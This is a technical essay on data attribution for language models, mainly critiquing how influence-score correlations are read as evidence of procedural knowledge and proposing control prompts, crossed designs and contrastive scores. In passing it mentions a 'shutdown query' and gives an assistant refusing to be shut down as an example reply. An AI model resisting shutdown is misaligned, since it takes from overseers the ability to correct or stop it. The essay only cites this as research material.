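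A high correlation doesn't explain why two gradients are similar. Suppose the corrected gradient of a reply about slopes has three perpendicular parts, one for the layout, one for the method and one for the particular numbers, with squared lengths of 60, 30 and 10. Two replies that differ only in their numbers then have a correlation of 90/100, or 0.9. The correlation is still 0.9 if the layout counts for 30 and the method for 60. It shows that the two replies depend on the same directions in parameter space, but not whether those directions have to do with numbered steps or with slopes. Control prompts can distinguish these cases. A pair of replies that shares the layout but not the method would have a correlation of 0.6 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

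### The case for procedural knowledge

Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the influence scores for every pair of their 100 queries, separately for each model. Pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Pairs of linear equations, which only the 35-billion-parameter model answered, averaged 0.16. Pairs of factual questions averaged 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one. Questions from different mathematical tasks also mostly had correlations near zero.

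Ruis and colleagues conclude from these figures that the scores reflect procedural knowledge in the pretraining data. If a model answered slope questions by retrieving stored results, each question would depend on the documents that contain its own calculations, and the profiles would be as unrelated as those for questions about Mount Everest and the capital of Belgium. If the model had learned a method, the documents that taught it the method would help with every slope question, whatever the numbers. The profiles of slope questions are correlated, and these questions have the procedure in common.

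They find further support in the differences between tasks. The correlations are strongest for the larger model on slope questions, where it can handle both positive and negative answers. It is less reliable at linear equations, which Ruis and colleagues had to restrict to equations in $x$ with a positive solution for it to reach 80 per cent accuracy. A model that has learned a method well should rely on the same documents each time, which it might not do with a method it has learned less well. But a model may also word its answers more uniformly when a task is easy for it, which would also raise the correlation.

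Ruis and colleagues compared the linear equations with control prompts and concluded that most of those correlations have superficial causes. They therefore claim that one query's scores strongly predict another's in only three of the four combinations of task and model.

The absence of correlation between tasks also limits the conclusion. Slopes, arithmetic and linear equations all require subtraction, and two of them require division, so a general skill in arithmetic might have produced some correlation. Ruis and colleagues report no evidence that models generalise from data about one type of reasoning to another. What the profiles share is specific to a task or to the way a model writes out that task.

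### What moves the figure

Every pair of slope questions involves the same procedure. With the smaller model, the correlations between their influence scores average 0.32 but reach 0.88. For linear equations, the average is 0.16 and the maximum is 0.95. The shared procedure can't explain why some pairs correlate more strongly than others. Ruis and colleagues print several pairs of queries in full, so readers can see what else differs between pairs.

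| Pair of questions | Model | What the replies share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15 | 7B | Steps, wording and the intermediate result 2 | 0.94 |
| (5 + 6) × 10 and (6 + 10) × 6 | 7B | Steps, and some of the wording | 0.49 |
| Slope through (94, 62) and (95, 19); slope through (90, 20) and (94, 64) | 35B | Everything except the numbers | 0.89 |
| Slope through (62, 31) and (61, 53); slope through (79, 47) and (80, 25) | 7B | Steps, wording and the answer −22, but not the line breaks | 0.55 |
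| Symbol for gold; name for a housefly larva | 7B | A short sentence with the answer in quotation marks | 0.63 |

The pair at 0.55 has the same answer and almost the same text, yet a lower correlation than the pair at 0.89, which has different answers. This counts against the idea that the model retrieves answers, since a shared answer should then bring the profiles closer together. It also suggests that line breaks matter a good deal. However, the two figures come from different models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the line breaks. (The smaller model's reply to the question about (79, 47) and (80, 25) in this pair also differs from the numbered list that Ruis and colleagues print elsewhere as its reply to the same points.)

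The arithmetic pairs make a better comparison because they come from the same model. Both questions in one pair require subtraction and then multiplication, and both in the other require addition and then multiplication. In the pair correlated at 0.94, the replies match word for word apart from the numbers and signs. In the pair correlated at 0.49, one reply says "let's multiply the result by 10", while the other introduces the multiplication with a longer sentence. The two pairs also differ in their first operation and their numbers, so wording may not account for the whole gap. Still, two replies that follow the same procedure can have quite different influence profiles.

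The questions about gold and houseflies share no fact and no method of calculation, yet their correlation of 0.63 is nearly twice the average among slope questions. This is the highest correlation among the 780 pairs of factual questions, so it is not typical. But it shows that writing the answers in a similar way can be enough to produce a correlation that, in another pair, would look like good evidence of shared reasoning.

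One reason may be that a token adds less to the reply's gradient when the model gives it a higher probability. There are many ways to begin a worked solution but only one correct value of 25 − 47, so a model that is confident in its arithmetic will give the wording lower probabilities than the results. The wording could then supply most of the gradient. Ruis and colleagues observe that the numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations, and suggest that the attention layers, which their scores leave out, may determine the numbers. Correlating profiles computed only from the tokens that state results would help separate these explanations.

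Ruis and colleagues conclude that procedure drives most of the correlation and formatting drives some of it. Their examples support the claim about formatting better than the claim about procedure, because no pair has the same procedure and a completely different layout. Ruis and colleagues have released all the correlations, so other researchers could test how well similarity of wording predicts the correlation across the 190 pairs of slope questions.

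### Five million documents and a few large scores

Ruis and colleagues report p-values below $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for many pairs of the same reasoning type. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as large as the one observed if the true correlation were zero. With $n$ independent documents, chance produces correlations of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.00045 for five million documents. A correlation of about 0.0025 is enough for a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-8}$, so a p-value below that threshold doesn't show whether the correlation is trivial or as strong as 0.9.

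They also describe "a strongly significant absence of correlation" for most other pairs, with p-values around 0.004. A correlation as small as 0.0013 gives this p-value. A small p-value is evidence against a correlation of exactly zero, so it cannot establish that there is no correlation. It is more sensible to conclude from their size alone that these correlations are too small to matter.

The usual test also assumes that no handful of documents dominates the data, but influence scores have a few very large values. If two profiles over five million documents are unrelated, giving the same 100 documents a score of 224 standard deviations above the average in both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5, although the other 99.998 per cent of documents still have unrelated scores.

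Scores this extreme are possible. Grosse and colleagues found that the scores for their shutdown query followed a power law with an exponent of 2.28, and a power law has finite variance only if its exponent is above 3. If all the positive scores in a ranking of five million followed that law, the top 100 would contribute about 94 per cent of the sum of squares. Ruis and colleagues also found a power law at the top of their rankings. Lower-ranked scores probably don't follow a power law, which would reduce the top 100's share, but the top documents could still largely determine $r$.

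In the extreme case, one document $d$ with a very long gradient accounts for nearly all the variation, and $C$ is proportional to $g_d g_d^{\top}$. The correlation between any two queries is then close to 1 if $d$ affects them in the same direction and close to −1 if it affects them in opposite directions.

Ruis and colleagues found correlations near zero for most unrelated queries, which rules out the extreme case. A few hundred pages of worked solutions could still dominate the profiles of only the slope questions. For the most highly correlated pairs of queries, they infer that almost all the influence of the five million documents is similar. That follows only if the agreement extends beyond the largest scores. Correlating ranks instead of scores would test this, as would leaving out the top and bottom thousand documents. Dividing each score by the length of the document's gradient would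 also help, but they describe that step only for the rankings they read.

### Comparing models of different sizes

The two Cohere models were trained on the same data and answered 36 of the same questions, 16 factual and 20 about slopes. For each shared question, Ruis and colleagues correlated its influence scores in one model with those in the other. The average correlation was 0.02, or 0.03 for slopes alone. The highest was 0.19, for the question about the capital of Belgium, and all the others were below 0.11. They infer that the larger model relies on very different data from the smaller one, and link this to the finding by Grosse and colleagues that influence becomes more abstract as models grow.

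Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten training sets. Six of the sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from methods for selecting useful data. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the training sets that gave small models a low loss also did so for large models.

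The losses of models with 57 million parameters were highly correlated with those of the largest models, which trained with 175 times as much compute. On some tests, this held even when the small models' answers were no more accurate than guesses. The correlation was weaker for two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially with the smallest models. It also varied between individual test items. It was high for the great majority of items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, but less so for SQuAD.

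Differences in model size do not explain why the two studies disagree. The largest model in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues had 19 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the larger Cohere model had five times as many as the smaller one. Different replies may explain part of the disagreement, because each Cohere model wrote its own answers and wording affects profiles. But both models gave identical answers about Belgium, and the correlation was still only 0.19.

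A more important difference is that Khaddaj and colleagues compare ten whole training sets, while Ruis and colleagues compare five million passages of 512 tokens. A model trained only on Wikipedia will differ a great deal from one trained on another source, but each passage has a tiny effect. Encyclopedias could help two models answer factual questions even if the pages that help most differ between the models.

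Khaddaj and colleagues also measured losses after real training runs, while influence scores are estimates from a single finished model. Errors in these estimates lower the correlation between two models' scores. Suppose a share $\rho_1$ of the variance in one model's scores and $\rho_2$ in the other's reflects real influence, and the rest is independent noise. The observed correlation is then the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$. With a true correlation of 0.8 and both shares at 5 per cent, the observed correlation would be 0.04.

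The scores could still contain such noise despite the high correlations within each model. Two queries on the same model share document gradients and an approximation of the curvature, so an error in either can push both profiles in the same direction. These errors would raise correlations within a model but not between models. Training the 7-billion-parameter model twice with different random seeds, and correlating the same query's profiles from the two runs, would show how much agreement to expect when the size doesn't change.

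Khaddaj and colleagues did test attribution scores across model sizes, but on image classifiers. They computed scores with TRAK on small networks and used them to predict how the largest network's outputs would change if it trained on different subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the linear datamodeling score was 0.21 with scores from the largest network itself and 0.19 with scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. The small networks' scores were therefore nearly as good as the large network's own, though neither predicted the changes well. In a separate experiment on language models, they used attributions from small models to choose training data for a model with 760 million parameters. The benefit began to decline only when the small models used a quarter of the large model's compute. Scores can therefore carry over between sizes when they are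 used to choose many examples or predict their combined effect.

The two Cohere models' rankings also overlap more at the top than a correlation of 0.03 suggests. Of the 20 documents that explain how to calculate a slope, 18 appeared in the top 100 for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one, so at least 6 appeared for both. With five million documents, this much overlap is very unlikely by chance. But those rankings used scores divided by gradient length, and the overlap covers only documents that someone had already identified as relevant. This suggests that some pages about slopes influenced both models, but that most of what makes the profiles of slope questions similar within one model does not carry over to the other.

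### Pooling documents by topic and format

If scores for single documents are too noisy to compare, they can be averaged over groups of documents. Suppose a document's group accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in its score and the rest is independent noise. If the group components of two queries' scores are perfectly correlated, the scores themselves will have a correlation of only 0.01 across individual documents. Averaging over 10,000 documents per group removes almost all the noise and raises the correlation to 0.99. Correlations between group averages are therefore not comparable in size with those reported by Ruis and colleagues.

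In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to OLMo3-7B, whose training corpus is openly available. They used a classifier to sort web pages and PDF documents from the corpus into 24 topics, such as literature or health, and 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial, which gives 576 bins. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar. Their pipeline scales every gradient to unit length, so a document cannot score highly just because its gradient is large.

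Their queries came from four multiple-choice benchmarks in a two-by-two design:

| | Social | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA, on everyday social situations | ARC-Challenge, on school science |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences | MMLU STEM |

If profiles depended on subject, the two social benchmarks should resemble each other. If they depended on whether a question needs reasoning, SocialIQA should resemble ARC-Challenge. Neither happened. Matlin and colleagues report that SocialIQA had correlations of 0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences, 0.22 with ARC-Challenge and 0.09 with MMLU STEM, while the other three benchmarks had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. (One caption gives the bottom of that range as 0.53.)

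They conclude that social reasoning draws on different parts of the corpus. But the three similar benchmarks all consist of exam questions on academic subjects, unlike SocialIQA, so their shared style could explain the pattern, as it could for the slope questions. They also find that social and scientific topics contrast more sharply for reasoning, where the largest difference is 0.91 standard deviations, than for knowledge, where it is 0.63. With only one benchmark in each cell, this result could be specific to SocialIQA rather than true of reasoning in general. Matlin and colleagues report that the contrast holds on a wider set of tests, including some on moral judgement and on understanding other people's beliefs.

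Pooling does not remove extreme values either. The bin for customer-support pages about literature scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA, but 7.31 below it for MMLU Social Sciences, 1.92 below for ARC-Challenge and 5.75 below for MMLU STEM. This bin appears to drive the contrast at least partly, although Matlin and colleagues cite the correlations over all 576 bins as confirmation that no single bin does. The squares of 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and 16² is 256, so this bin accounts for 44 per cent of the variance in the SocialIQA profile. Without it, SocialIQA's correlations with the other three benchmarks would rise from 0.06, 0.22 and 0.09 to about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.35. SocialIQA would still be the outlier, but by a smaller margin.

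It is also one of the smallest bins, with about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion classified documents. Matlin and colleagues sampled all bins about equally to measure the rare ones. Their profiles therefore estimate how a typical document of each kind affects a benchmark, not how much each kind contributed to the model in total.

They then used machine unlearning to test whether the influential documents matter. Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it gets worse at predicting chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they made the model unlearn the most influential documents for a benchmark and, separately, random documents from the same topic, then compared the drops in accuracy. Three random seeds per topic gave 72 comparisons for each benchmark.

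| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning influential documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect is clear for SocialIQA and weak or absent for the two knowledge benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. A revised abstract reports that the selective damage also appears in two other models with open training data, though the map of influential regions differs between them. Because the experiment compares documents within the same topic, it supports the ranking of documents for SocialIQA. It doesn't test whether the model learned from the same documents for benchmarks with correlated profiles. One could test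 this by unlearning the influential documents for MMLU STEM and checking whether accuracy on ARC-Challenge also falls while accuracy on SocialIQA does not.

The unlearning experiment adjusted the parameters of a model that had already trained on the chosen documents. Ai2, the institute that develops the OLMo models, describes the experiment as a causal test of what happens when researchers delete the data behind an ability, although nobody deleted any training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) calls unlearning an imperfect proxy for changing the data, because suppressed behaviour can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, and because unlearning can damage related knowledge. A drop in SocialIQA accuracy may therefore include damage to abilities that the chosen documents never taught.

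## Control prompts as a test of surface similarity

Control prompts look like the real questions but need no reasoning or recall. They can help show whether correlated replies share a method or only wording and layout. If slope questions correlate because of their wording and layout, a control that shares these should correlate with them about as strongly as they do with each other. If they correlate because they share a method, the control should correlate with them much less.

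Surface similarity is a serious candidate explanation for high influence, at least in small models. Grosse and colleagues found a link between word overlap and high influence in these models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) finds the same link with a sampling method, though that test used only 400 training examples. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) compares K-FAC influence rankings with BM25 word-overlap rankings over 100 queries on several small models. The influence ranking predicted the top of the BM25 ranking better than vice versa. This would happen if influential documents usually share words with the query, but many documents that share words have little influence.

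A high correlation with the control shows that surface features alone can produce a correlation that high. A low correlation is weaker evidence, because it counts against the surface explanation only if the control really has the surface features in question.

### Twenty control questions for each model

Ruis and colleagues wrote 10 factual and 10 reasoning control prompts for each of their two models. Each prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it.

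The factual controls are reading-comprehension questions about invented things. One contains a statement that the tallest mountain on the planet Zog is Wirtu, at 29,029 feet, followed by a question about the name and height of the planet's largest mountain. The smaller model gives the same height for Mount Everest, so the control resembles the original question in topic, wording and number. Another control replaces the Crab Nebula in the constellation Taurus with a Goat Nebula in the constellation Minotaur.

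One of the reasoning controls is "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The correct answer to the real question about the points (79, 47) and (80, 25) is also -22. The larger model answered a similar control about a line with slope 6. Other controls state the number of children on a bus, marbles in a jar or bananas on a tree, and then ask for that number. They also include the instruction to think step by step, as the real questions do.

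### How strongly the controls correlate

The control with the slope of −22 has an average correlation of 0.05 with the slope questions, compared with 0.32 among the slope questions. This is the main evidence against the surface explanation. Correlations for individual pairs can be higher, and in their post about the project, Ruis and colleagues give 0.2 for one slope question and one reasoning control.

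For the 35-billion-parameter model, correlations between the controls and the other question sets range from 0.05 to 0.10. These must be averages over groups, because the pair about the Crab and Goat Nebulas has a correlation of −0.03. Ruis and colleagues infer that format or topic can produce a correlation of at least 0.10 without any reasoning.

The reasoning controls correlate only weakly with one another, averaging 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.10 for the larger one. The highest correlation, 0.38, is between the question about 21 children and the one about 132 marbles. Both replies are one short sentence that repeats the number, so a shared format seems to be enough to produce a correlation above the average for slope questions.

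Another pair of controls is harder to explain, because the replies look nothing alike but their profiles have a correlation of 0.35. The larger model answered the question about the line with slope 6 by explaining at length what a slope is, and the question about bananas with a single sentence. The correlation is about 0.2 among documents with positive scores and 0.44 among those with negative scores. Ruis and colleagues suggest that some documents may generally make replies of this type less likely. Whatever the cause, the profiles of two replies can correlate even when the replies share no format or calculation.

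To compare whole groups, Ruis and colleagues set a threshold for each type of reasoning, equal to the highest correlation between any question of that type and any query outside it. For the larger model's slope questions, the threshold is 0.30. (Their general description includes only outside queries that don't involve reasoning, while their slope example includes every query that isn't about slopes.) They then counted how many of the 190 pairs within each group have a correlation above the threshold.

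| Questions | Pairs above the threshold | Share of 190 | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 | 73% | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 | 63% | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic, 7B | 84 | 44% | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 | 18% | 0.95 |

For factual questions, 5 of 780 pairs exceed the threshold in the smaller model and none do in the larger one. Because of these counts, Ruis and colleagues attribute the correlations between linear equations mainly to superficial features, but not the correlations in the other three groups.

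The counts support ranking the four groups better than they support dividing them into three successes and one failure. More than half of the arithmetic pairs fall below the threshold, and no stated rule makes 44 per cent a success and 18 per cent a failure. A shared method may still explain the correlation of a pair below the threshold, because the threshold is only the largest correlation that arose without that method.

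The control prompts have higher and more variable influence per nat than the reasoning questions, so the reasoning questions' low and steady influence isn't simply due to how the prompts look. But a control reply copies its answer and is often short, so it probably contains few nats, which alone would raise its influence per nat.

Code is also over-represented among the influential documents for the control prompts. However, scientific preprints are less over-represented for the reasoning controls than for the reasoning questions, and Wikipedia is less over-represented for the factual controls than for the factual questions. This suggests that the preprints are more likely than code to be specifically connected to reasoning.

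### Where the controls fall short

Ruis and colleagues matched the control prompts to the real questions and let the models write the replies. But an influence score concerns the reply. The smaller model answers the question about (79, 47) and (80, 25) with a numbered list, while its reply to the slope control is four sentences of prose with no coordinates, list or subtraction. So the control lacks most of the layout whose effect it should measure.

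Suppose again that a control with exactly the same layout would have a correlation of 0.6 with a slope question. If the layout parts of the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 1/12, the correlation drops to 0.05, the figure Ruis and colleagues found. So a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a large effect of layout.

The reply to the slope control also includes part of the procedure. It defines the slope as "the change in y-coordinates divided by the change in x-coordinates", although the model doesn't do the division. If pages that state this rule were responsible for the correlation between slope questions, they should help with the control reply too, and its correlation should be well above 0.05. It isn't, which suggests that the slope questions have something else in common, either the steps of the calculation or their layout. The low correlation is also hard to reconcile with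 the interpretation of the top-ranked documents, many of which state the rule as a formula.

Copying is a further problem because a model usually assigns very high probability to words it copies from the prompt, so these words contribute little to the reply's gradient. This probably makes the pair about the two nebulas weak evidence against the surface explanation. Both replies contain the long phrase "supernova remnant and pulsar wind nebula" and the correlation is still −0.03, but each reply takes the phrase from its prompt, so the phrase probably adds almost nothing to either gradient. The stock phrases of a slope reply, such as "we can use the following steps", do not appear in the prompt, so they could have a much larger effect on the profile.

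One possible remedy is to change the query function. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the negative log-odds. For a token with probability $p$, this is

$$\nabla\left[-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right] = \frac{\nabla(-\log p)}{1-p}$$

The division multiplies the gradient by 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and by 100 for one with probability 0.99. This change and a rule that counts only the highest-scoring tokens of each document together raised the share of responsible documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points in tests on facts with known sources. In slope replies, the division would give more weight to results such as 25 − 47 = −22, which currently count for little when the model is confident. It would also give more weight to copied words, so the replies would still need careful matching.

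There is less evidence than the 190 pairs in each group suggest, because the pairs come from only 20 questions and each question belongs to 19 of them. Suppose layout alone determines the correlations, 16 of the 20 slope replies share a layout, and the other four each have their own. Then 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs would be highly correlated, which is the count for the smaller model. This doesn't show that layout was responsible, but the smaller model's printed slope replies do include at least two layouts, a numbered list and a formula followed by substitutions. A fair margin of error would come from resampling the 20 questions rather than the 190 pairs.

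There are also few controls, and they don't imitate every task. The printed reasoning controls are about slopes or counting things, so they look nothing like (5 − 3) × 12 or 5x + 21 = 91. The threshold is demanding in one respect, because it is the maximum over at least 1,200 pairs, but only 200 of these pairs combine a question of the given type with a reasoning control, and even fewer include a control that resembles the question. If Ruis and colleagues had included controls with the layout of a worked solution, the thresholds might have been much higher. The linear equations, whose results they attribute mainly to superficial causes, also lacked controls that resembled them.

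### Crossing procedure with format

A stricter test would vary the procedure and the format independently. For example, a model could calculate either the slope or the midpoint of the line between two points. Both answers can begin with the coordinates, state a formula, substitute the numbers and give a result. Either can be written as a numbered list or a paragraph of prose. Two answers can therefore share the procedure, the format, both or neither. The table gives invented correlations for four simple explanations.

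| Pair of replies | Only format matters | Only procedure matters | Each contributes separately | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, same format | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Same procedure, different format | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Different procedure, same format | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Different procedure, different format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four explanations predict the same figure for pairs that share both procedure and format, so such pairs cannot distinguish between the explanations. Ruis and colleagues generally found the highest correlations for these pairs.

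Pairs of prompts with the same procedure but different formats directly test for procedural knowledge. If a slope calculation in a numbered list has a profile similar to that of one in prose, a shared layout cannot be the reason. If the correlation disappears when the format changes, a high correlation between slopes and midpoints in the same format would show that a shared format is enough to produce similar profiles. A low one would mean that the profiles depend on the combination of procedure and format, as might happen if a model learned slopes from pages that all present them in the same way. The model would still know a method, but its knowledge would be narrower than the word "procedural" suggests.

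The last row measures the background. The controls about the slope of 6 and the bananas show that the background may not be zero, so the other three figures mean little until a researcher has compared them with it.

Combining five procedures, four formats and five sets of numbers would give 100 queries, as many as Ruis and colleagues scored for each model. Of the 4,950 pairs of queries, 200 would share both procedure and format, 750 only the procedure, 1,000 only the format and 3,000 neither. To test for an effect of procedure, a researcher could repeatedly shuffle the procedure labels among queries with the same format and count how often the difference between pairs that share a procedure and pairs that don't is at least as large as with the real labels.

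The model can write the replies, with instructions in the prompt about the format. These are replies the model would actually give, but they may not follow the instructions exactly. Alternatively, the experimenter can write the replies, since influence functions can score any text. The format then matches exactly, but the wording may be improbable under the model. Improbable tokens have large gradients, which would exaggerate the effect of format.

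An even closer control would keep the reply identical and change only the prompt. One prompt would ask for the slope, and the other would include a complete worked solution and ask the model to repeat it, so only the first would require a calculation. The two gradients might still differ for reasons unrelated to slopes, because copying makes the model nearly certain of every token. An experimenter would have to check which tokens contribute to each gradient.

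Some recent studies vary wording and content separately, but for facts and training samples rather than procedures. *Select or Project?* (2026) paraphrases each training sample and checks whether the paraphrase's gradient is closer to the original's than to those of other samples. In a second version, the fine-tuned model writes a new reply to the paraphrased prompt. This test corresponds to the row with the same content and a different format. A closer match to the original would show that gradients depend on more than exact wording, but a paraphrase usually keeps the names and numbers, which may be enough to identify the original.

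*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests the opposite case with control documents. It fine-tunes a model on invented facts, such as new functions that always return a particular value, and words the test questions differently from every training document. It then adds irrelevant documents that imitate the format of the question. A method that relies on wording will rank these distractors above the documents that taught the fact. In the slope study, the equivalent would be documents with the exact layout of a slope solution but a different calculation. If they scored as high as real slope solutions, layout alone could explain the ranking.

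### Adjusting a correlation for a control

When a control shares some features with two queries, it is natural to ask how much of their correlation remains after removing its contribution. The standard tool is the partial correlation. It subtracts from each query's profile the part that a straight-line fit can predict from the control's profile, and then correlates what remains. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the queries, and $r_{1c}$ and $r_{2c}$ are their correlations with the control, it equals

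$$r_{12 \cdot c} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1c}\, r_{2c}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1c}^2)(1 - r_{2c}^2)}}$$

Take two slope questions with the average correlation of 0.32. If both have a correlation of 0.05 with the control, the result is

$$\frac{0.32 - 0.05^2}{1 - 0.05^2} \approx 0.318$$

Adjusting for a control prompt has a small effect on the correlation between the two questions. If each question has a correlation of 0.30 with the control, the partial correlation is $(0.32 - 0.09)/(1 - 0.09) \approx 0.25$, down from 0.32. A control would need a correlation of about 0.57 with both questions to reduce it to zero. Adjusting for ten controls at once also changes little. If each has a correlation of 0.05 with both questions and none with the other controls, the partial correlation is about 0.30.

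The calculation removes only what the control's profile contains, so a control with the wrong layout leaves the effect of layout in place. We therefore can't conclude that nearly all of the 0.32 comes from the procedure.

The partial correlation can also mislead when the control is perfect. Suppose layout causes the entire correlation of 0.32, and the control has exactly the same layout as the questions but nothing else in common with them. Its correlation with each question is then also 0.32, and the partial correlation is $(0.32 - 0.32^2)/(1 - 0.32^2) \approx 0.24$. Three quarters of the correlation seems to remain, although the procedure contributed nothing, because the control's profile also reflects its own content and so measures layout imprecisely. The figure of 0.25 for a control at 0.30 is therefore close to what layout alone would produce.

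If the control prompts are well matched, comparing them directly with the questions is more informative than statistical adjustment. When the questions have a value of 0.32, surface similarity explains nearly all of it if the control's value is 0.30, but little of it if the control's value is 0.05. Statistical adjustment can't make up for poorly matched replies.

### The influence contrast

Another way to remove surface features is to compute an influence contrast for each document before ranking or correlating the scores. The contrast is the document's influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one. The two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the property under study.

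*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) introduced the method to find the training examples behind errors in generated text. Suppose a model summarises an article about England's football team and writes that China reached the quarter-finals. Someone corrects the summary with as few changes as possible, here by replacing "China" with "England". Each training example's score is its influence on the erroneous summary minus its influence on the corrected one. A high score means the example favours the error over the correction. *Under the Influence* reverses the subtraction, so positive values favour the correct sentence.

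Ladhak and colleagues explain why this contrast matters more for generating text than for classification. A classifier with two labels can only make one more likely by making the other less likely, so influence on the wrong label already reflects the comparison between them. A language model can make both versions of a summary more likely at once, for instance by getting better at writing about football. Removing the examples that most influence the erroneous summary might make the model worse at football summaries without making it prefer "England" to "China". They found the contrast critical to tracing errors they had planted in the training data.

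In the notation of the influence score, with $q^+$ for the correct version and $q^-$ for the incorrect one, the contrast is

$$\Delta(z) = \text{score}(z, q^+) - \text{score}(z, q^-) = \big(\nabla \ell(q^+) - \nabla \ell(q^-)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The tokens before the first difference have the same context in both versions, so their gradients are identical and cancel exactly. In "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", only the last word's gradient remains. In "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?", only the first word's gradient cancels exactly. The gradients for tokens after the first difference cancel only partly, because the model predicts those tokens from different contexts.

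In an invented example of the effect on a ranking, the correct reply is a complete worked solution that ends with a slope of −22, and the incorrect reply is the same text with 22 at the end.

| Document | Influence on "−22" | Influence on "22" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe with numbered steps | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Lesson on rising and falling lines | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Guide to hill roads, with every slope positive | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
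| Weather report with many temperatures below zero | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The recipe ranks first by ordinary influence on the correct reply because it helps with the layout. It helps the incorrect reply just as much, so its contrast is zero, and the lesson ranks first by contrast. The guide to hill roads has a fairly high influence on the correct reply but even more influence on the incorrect one.

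The weather report teaches nothing about slopes, but it moves up to second place because it makes minus signs more likely and the two replies differ in a minus sign. The contrast can't remove this kind of influence. *Under the Influence* warns that, in general, a document may have a high influence score because of a feature that merely occurs together with the property of interest. The contrast limits such features to those that differ between the two sentences. A document can still favour "himself" over "herself" because of, for example, the grammatical agreement with "boy", the word itself or the gender of the people in the text.

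Scaling also affects how well shared features cancel. *Under the Influence* scales each sentence's corrected gradient to unit length before subtracting. If the gradients originally have lengths of 4 and 5, a shared feature that contributes 10 to both raw scores contributes 2.5 to one scaled score and 2 to the other, so subtracting leaves 0.5. The contrast works best when the two gradients have similar lengths before scaling, which is less likely if the model assigns one sentence a much lower probability than the other.

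The method needs a minimal pair and someone who knows which version is correct. Both are easy to provide for an agreement error or a wrong country. *Under the Influence* found that, for some properties, the correct sentence alone gives a similar ranking. An open-ended reply, such as an assistant's refusal to be shut down, has no obvious counterpart that differs in only one property. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* studies grammar, which suits the method, and traces a model's preferences rather than its general ability to predict a sentence.

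Ladhak and colleagues calculate the contrast without the formula above. They train one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected outputs and another on the erroneous outputs, often with only five examples. They then score each training example by subtracting its loss under the second copy from its loss under the first. An example that supports the error gets a high score because its loss rises under the first copy and falls under the second. For small steps, this score is equivalent to the similarity between the example's gradient and the difference between the two copies' parameters. Computing it requires only forward passes on the training examples, which take less compute than gradients. Because individual scores are noisy, they then train a classifier to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones.

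The contrast could also improve the test of procedural knowledge. For each slope question, an experimenter could pair the correct solution with one that has the same layout and coordinates but divides the change in x by the change in y. Taking the difference between their influence scores would remove most of the effect of layout. If these differences still correlated across slope questions with different numbers, layout would no longer be a plausible explanation for the correlation. A memorised phrase for the formula would still be a plausible explanation, so the wording of the formula would also have to vary between questions.

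Other studies vary the training data instead of the prompt. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) deletes one sentence from a training example and compares the example's influence with and without it. The query function is the average log-probability of correct answers to a set of problems. The difference in influence estimates how much the sentence contributes, and an experimenter could use it to compare a sentence that contains a calculation with a heading or a stock phrase. Deleting a sentence also changes the context for everything after it, so part of the difference may come from later sentences becoming harder to predict.

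*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, changes facts in the training data, such as by replacing Italy with Canada, and traces the model's resulting false answers. Pages that are merely about the right subject can't explain a false answer, so a method gets no credit for finding them. The attribution methods did better than the simpler baselines at this task. *Concept Influence* (2026) changes the query function instead and scores documents by their effect on a concept inside the model. Standard influence functions gave high scores to examples with similar syntax, while the concept-based scores were higher for examples closer in meaning to the behaviour under study.

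## Tests where the responsible data are known

Researchers can also check influence scores by controlling the training data so that they know which documents taught a model something. A good attribution method should rank those documents near the top.

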